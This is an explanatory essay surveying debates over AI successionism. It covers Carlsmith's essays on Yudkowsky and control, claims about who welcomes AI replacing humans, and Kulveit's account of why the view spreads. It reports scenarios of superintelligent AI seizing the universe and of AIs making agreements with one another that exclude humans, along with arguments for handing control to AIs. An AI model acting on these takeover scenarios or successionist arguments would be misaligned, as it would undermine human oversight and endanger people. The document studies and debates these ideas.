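People who don't trust nature, intelligence or competition will want someone to steer the future, and Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile gives them a reason to be very strict about who does it. For example, a powerful mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one wonderful experience repeated forever.

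Carlsmith sketches the reasoning behind this. Suppose *U* measures what is truly valuable and *V* is a slightly mistaken version of it. Among the options people normally face, those that score well on *V* also tend to score well on *U*. But a superintelligence that maximises *V* can search a far larger range of options, including arrangements of matter nobody has seen. If *U* and *V* are no longer correlated there, the option that scores best on *V* will on average score no better on *U* than one picked at random. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter would be worthless. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as a proof, because it leaves open when and why the correlation would disappear.

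The same reasoning applies to differences between humans. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree about most everyday choices with those who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, an outcome Yudkowsky thinks would destroy almost all value. Someone who took this reasoning to its limit could not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self if a book or a love affair had changed them slightly. Yudkowsky does not go that far. He could say that humans would mostly agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended.

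Deep atheism can also seem to justify grabbing power. Carlsmith quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander hopes for a "Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values from competition. Yudkowsky thinks someone will have to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gives the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he does not propose doing it. Carlsmith asks what else people could do with that much power. A human who seized the universe for a good cause would be reasoning much like an AI that seized it to make paperclips.

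He finds at least some versions of deep atheism plausible, and in the lecture he warned against rejecting a claim just because people could use it to justify something frightening.

### Being nicer than Clippy

Carlsmith's alternative draws on how decent people treat others who want different things. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine that extremely slow-moving aliens had trapped him in a computer, and that their society had something like factory farming, which he would want to change. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was "nice" and would not simply slaughter the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed.

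In "Being nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith argues that this niceness has to be more than a preference for some arrangement of matter, because anyone who cared only about that would kill the aliens and put their atoms to better use. In theory, a strict utilitarian with enough power would do so as readily as a paperclip maximizer. For a nice person, the fact that the aliens do not want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness rules out killing and enslaving others, and it includes helping them when that requires little sacrifice. It doesn't require giving everyone whatever they want, since some people are sadists. If the aliens were peaceful, did not suffer, and used all their resources to make paperclips, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone.

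Liberal societies turn this attitude into rules about boundaries. People control their own bodies, homes and property, and their neighbours may not interfere just because they could make better use of them. But nobody may torture a child at home, and Carlsmith would also forbid people to abuse digital minds on their own computers.

He tests these rules on an imaginary sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they fill their garages with boxes of paperclips, which a liberal would regard as their own business. But they are smarter and better organised than everyone else, and through fair trade and honest persuasion they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They never hurt anyone, and everyone else keeps far more than people have today, but most of the resources in the universe become paperclips.

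Carlsmith concedes a lot to critics of control. He compares opposing the sect to racing another country to settle empty land, and resisting AIs that kill people to fighting off an invasion. People may compete with the sect, but they do not have the same justification for using force against it. He also thinks that if we come to share the world with AIs that are moral patients and at least as intelligent as humans, they should probably have some say in how it is run. Yudkowsky once proposed having an AI do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith asks why such a plan should count only humans. He says that excluding AIs just because they are not human really would be speciesism.

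On this view, Panickssery could still favour humans in her own life and argue for a future in which they thrive. But that preference alone would not justify excluding existing AIs from decisions about a society they share with her.

Carlsmith accepts some criticisms of control, but he approves of some deliberate influence over the future, including over the values of those who will live in it. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to turn nearly all reachable resources into paperclips, even if this violated nobody's rights. Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary would not prevent this, because a sect that wanted it could gain power by consent. A society could obey its laws and vote fairly while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. To prevent that, people or AIs who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith's example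 of good control is the eradication of smallpox, which was natural but which people were right to end.

Carlsmith also cares how people use this influence. *On the abolition of man* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses C. S. Lewis's fear that one generation will learn to engineer the values of all later ones, so that a few hundred people rule over billions. Lewis thought they would be tyrants unless they answered to an objective morality. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, partly because creating Bob instead of Alice is different from brainwashing Alice to make her like Bob. But he thinks developers already treat AIs in ways that would be unacceptable if done to humans, which could be a serious wrong if AIs become moral patients.

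### What if one side is far stronger?

Kindness may go unreturned, as in Soares's parable of the Ant Queen. Carlsmith opens the series with a real case. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not see him as one.

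Liberal norms have practical benefits when the parties are about equally strong, because each can gain from cooperation and lose from conflict. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much stronger that humans will have nothing to offer them and no way to defend themselves. The AIs might then make agreements with one another and leave humans out. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this worry, and he expects humans to fare badly if agents that do not care about humans hold nearly all the power.

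A commenter on that essay objected to the broader idea that adding powerful agents with different values always makes people worse off. If it did, population growth would be bad too, since it reduces each person's share of power, yet the commenter doubted that people would be better off with 800 million humans on Earth than with 8 billion. The commenter also allowed that things could go very badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans. The comparison with population growth is a good reason not to fear every AI with unusual goals. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because new people are only about as strong as the people already here.

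Carlsmith hopes that humans and AIs will have roughly comparable power at some important stages. During those stages, a fair offer could give AIs with different values a reason to cooperate with humans. He does not work out what the offer would be. A LessWrong reviewer who admires Carlsmith's series and agrees with most of its direct claims still says that "no such viable plan exists" for dealing with superintelligence.

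The reviewer is right that the essays do not explain how to make an AI keep respecting boundaries once it no longer has to. But they suggest an easier goal for alignment than Yudkowsky's. He thinks a superintelligence that nobody can correct is safe only if it wants exactly what humans would want on reflection. Yet people could tolerate an AI with very different values if it reliably left them alone with a decent share of resources. Its makers would have to build in that restraint while they still had the power to correct their mistakes.

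## Is successionism a real position or a strawman?

Some people do hold the view that critics of successionism attack, but others get the same label for saying something much weaker. Writers on both sides often run three claims together:

1. The forecast: AI will take over from humans.
2. The ideal: some possible AI would be so good that people should want it to take over.
3. The endorsement: the kind of succession that is now likely would be good, and people should hasten it.

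A person can accept the forecast, the ideal or the endorsement and reject the others. Hendrycks fears that the forecast will come true and wants to prevent it. Alexander accepts a version of the ideal, but he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the AIs he would trust with the future "won't appear by default". Someone who accepts the endorsement has a reason to hurry AI along, but neither Hendrycks nor Alexander does.

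### What the best-known advocates claim

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an essay by David Price about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reprints part of the essay. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes more of the interview, in which Sutton called humans the most interesting part of the universe for now, but said that if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

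Sutton accepted human extinction under a condition, and that is shocking even without exaggeration. But he did not say that the condition holds, and he told Patel that succession could go badly. Landymore's headline caricatures his position, since Sutton was speaking on the record about what he could accept.

The evidence about Page is second-hand. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalled that during the quarrel with Musk, Page called digital life a natural and "desirable" next step. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". These remarks put him close to endorsing AI succession. But the best-known ones come from that quarrel, as retold by people who disagreed with him, so any qualifications he made may have been lost.

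Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, comes closest to endorsing AI succession. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Beff Jezos, started the movement in 2022. He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that captures more and more energy, and he wants people to speed this process up. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On its website, the movement professed "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

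Even Verdon's support for AI succession may depend on AIs being sentient. A commenter on Panickssery's post who had followed Verdon's reasoning said that Verdon expects AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience. Building AI as fast as possible leaves little time to check whether AIs will be sentient.

Many people who use the e/acc label may not want succession. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Yet Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* declares that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of succession.

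Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humans should want it to take over from them. He can be scornful about humans, and once wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But a successor could be unworthy, so his position does not commit him to welcoming whichever AI comes first.

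Other scientists accept the outcome they forecast. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects humans to lose their place as "the crown of creation" and thinks "that's okay", because he sees beauty in being a small part of a universe growing more complex. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, thinks that losing our species would be less of a tragedy than missing the chance to seed a far more diverse future, according to the description of his episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory.

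### How many people hold the view?

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should just be a tool for people. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

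The guests Vox's reporter met over drinks afterwards wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who want to enhance people with technology but keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how humans and machines should merge, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

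The researcher's remark is good evidence that the view exists inside the industry, but it shows little about how common the view is, because people who accept an invitation to such an event are not typical of their colleagues. Vox had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so outsiders cannot check who said what.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told The Wall Street Journal that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those few hold very influential positions. He did not estimate how many people hold this view.

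In 2024, Critch guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports his estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior. These guesses are probably the source of the claim that "5 to 10%" of AI developers accept replacement.

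Critch based his 2024 guess on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. He also uses "successionism" broadly. He lists selfishness and short-sightedness among the attitudes that lead to it, but someone who doesn't care what happens to humanity may not think that AI deserves to inherit the world.

The true number of successionists could be higher or lower. Some may keep quiet to protect their jobs, since Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". But the commenter who had followed Verdon's reasoning suspected that most successionists are trolling more than stating a considered belief.

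AI Frontiers treats utilitarians at AI companies as a bigger threat than accelerationists. If AIs could turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans can, a strict utilitarian would give the AIs everything. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly.

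The complaint about caricature is strongest here. Shulman, Bostrom and Adelstein discuss an ideal, namely what some possible AIs would deserve or do well. Much of the evidence about company staff consists of ties to effective altruism, including marriages and a shared house. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but warns that they might risk it for a chance at vast AI happiness. They might, but people often hold a moral theory without acting on its most extreme implications.

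Panickssery similarly thinks that a large fraction of AI safety researchers would rather have a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI replace humanity than let human descendants spread to other planets more slowly. She gives no figures, and two commenters on her post questioned whether an aligned AI would replace anyone. One said it would do so only if that were right, which seemed very unlikely because improving the world starts from a world that already has people in it. The other said that if AI killed everyone, alignment would have failed, since most people don't want that. A third commenter thought Panickssery had reason to worry, because most humans might decide on reflection that having an unenhanced child is a form of abuse.

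None of these estimates comes from a survey asking developers or the public whether they would accept replacement. One commenter guessed that preferences vary so much that no outcome would suit more than half the population. Panickssery replied that most people very probably don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. She is likely right, but polling could also show how many people accept the ideal while rejecting the endorsement.

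### The plastic forest

L Rudolf L uses a parable to show what he thinks is wrong with successionist reasoning. Someone enjoying a walk in the woods meets a "Forest Successionist", who offers a forest of plastic plants and drones that is greener and has more birds than the real one. The walker answers that real plants grow, smell nice, vary, and shelter insects. The successionist promises plastic plants with more of each property, and calls the walker's attachment to real ones backward.

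The lesson is close to Yudkowsky's point that human value is fragile, because nobody can define happiness, love or meaning exactly enough for an AI to maximise it safely. L Rudolf L points out that common candidates for the ultimate value have the same problem. Random noise maximises complexity by one standard measure, and a dispersed cloud of gas maximises entropy. He thinks Faggella escapes the problem only by inventing a word, "potentia", for what Faggella values.

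Several readers thought the parable was a strawman. One said that plastic plants would obviously make a forest worse, and described a better forest with trees as tall as redwoods that grow their own handholds and walkways. Some trees would bear peaches or walnuts, glowing mushrooms would light the paths at night, nothing would bite, and the bears would never attack people. The reader added that most American forests are already the product of abrupt human change, since loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods, so someone who dislikes sudden change would have to explain why a sudden restoration would be bad.

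This reader agreed that maximising a formula for value would be a mistake, but thought people could prefer AI successors for ordinary reasons. The reader imagined someone in the future who knows a compassionate, intelligent and poetic AI, and chooses to let it carry on as a descendant instead of having children.

Choosing the better forest is a fair answer to the parable, but the reader would not want that forest to replace every other forest on Earth, because variety has value too. The value of variety is also a reason to create wonderful AIs alongside humans rather than replace all humans with them.

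Another reader thought the Forest Successionist was clearly right and could not work out what the walker believed. L Rudolf L calls distant human descendants "us" and AIs "them", but this reader felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. When someone asked whether they would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, the reader answered that they did not plan to have children, and did not think today's robots were conscious or generally better than babies. At least one reader, then, sincerely held something like the view L Rudolf L was attacking.

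A third reader defended Faggella, but spoke only for their own interpretation of him. They saw the worthy successor project as an inquiry into whether humans must stay in charge, which doesn't assume that AIs will replace them. In their view, the inquiry covers what kind of process should govern the future, such as a democracy or something more decentralised, and what people most want to preserve. The reader wanted humanity to reflect for a long time before deciding, and feared that refusing to consider these questions could lead to enormous suffering among AIs kept under human control.

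The defence is only partly right. Faggella does leave room for disagreement, as he showed by inviting Carson, but *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life* describes his podcast as being about "what's after man" and how to "define and create a worthy successor". This assumes that there should be a successor, though it leaves open what the successor should be like.

### Why might successionism spread?

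Kulveit tries to explain the appeal of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025. He thinks the view is false and dangerous, but the essay is mostly about why it might spread whether or not it is true. An idea can spread by relieving tension between a person's other beliefs, and Kulveit thinks people who build AI have a lot of that tension. Most of them know the basic arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they go on building it and want to see themselves as good. They may also be sad that human abilities will matter less, dread a catastrophe, and want to be on the winning side. And they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

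Successionism relieves all of this tension. It casts AI builders as heroes, puts them on the right side of history, and promises a good future. Nobody has to design such an ideology, because people constantly recombine old ideas and the most comforting combinations catch on. Kulveit finds the ingredients in misanthropy, campaigns against racism and speciesism, the idea of AIs as our children, and claims about destiny. He adds that chatbots can spread some of these ideas, for example by persuading users that the chatbots are conscious.

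He also says that successionists often use a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they endorse succession and, when challenged, retreat to the safer claim that some form of it may happen one day and could even be desirable.

Kulveit gives no example of anyone making this retreat. Sutton might be one, because he sounded more cautious in 2025 than in 2023, but he may only have been stating the same view more carefully. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might choose to hand over power. A commenter thought this conceded too much, because many successionists would say that is all they ever meant.

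Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that such forces are powerful but thought the essay was a small step backwards. He said it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts: a neutral one on how systems of belief spread, one refuting successionism, and one applying the theory to successionism. He thought someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. He said accelerationists and safety advocates had long been diagnosing each other's psychology, and Kulveit had given his own side a more sophisticated weapon. Ngo admitted to making a similar mistake in a post about "wokeness".

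Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom, and had made notes on it, but thought that subject was less neglected. When he explained the theory without an example, readers did not see the point. He said that explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, so any single example would have been controversial. He accepted that he should have used several.

Ngo's comparison with AI safety is a serious problem for Kulveit. A LessWrong reader who recommended the essay wondered whether believing doom is very likely might also be comforting, since further bad news then hurts less and a person's own failures matter less. Kulveit could explain this belief and successionism in the same way, which would leave open whether either is true.

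Another commenter doubted that successionists feel the distress Kulveit describes, and thought most had never seriously considered the dangers. A commenter who sympathised with succession argued that if humans are likely to discover an easy way to destroy themselves even without AI, building powerful AI may be the best chance for any intelligence to survive. This commenter did not work in AI, so was not making the argument to relieve guilt about building it.

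When a different critic said that careful reasoning leads some people to successionism, Kulveit answered that such reasoning probably explains few cases. He argued that questions about value are so hard that someone can find a profound-sounding argument for almost anything, and he thought almost no philosophers endorsed the forms of successionism he described. Only people who already think the arguments for successionism are bad will find this persuasive, so Ngo's point about answering those arguments first still applies.

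Kulveit's theory predicts that successionism should appeal most to the people closest to AI development. Critch's estimates cannot test this because they have no comparison group. Even if successionism were more common among developers, the reason might be that people who don't mind the end of humanity are more willing to build AI.

Commenters also argued about whether to fight successionism with slogans. One turned Kulveit's counterarguments into lines such as "AI Now is too soon" and "Satan was a flatterer too", but after reading Ngo's objection felt bad about making ammunition. Another replied that human survival requires winning, and that even abusive slogans might have a place in public debate. A third feared that catchy phrases would polarise people, and that language models might be better at producing them than at maintaining humane institutions. The commenter added that bakers don't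 advertise bread as free of anthrax, because people already trust the institutions that keep it safe.

Slogans would work best against the view that humanity's end should be hurried, since that view can affect what companies do now and a short phrase can express the objection to it. They work less well against the view that a wiser humanity might one day choose a successor. One proposed slogan calls replacement by AI "Literally Fascism", which doesn't distinguish between the two views.
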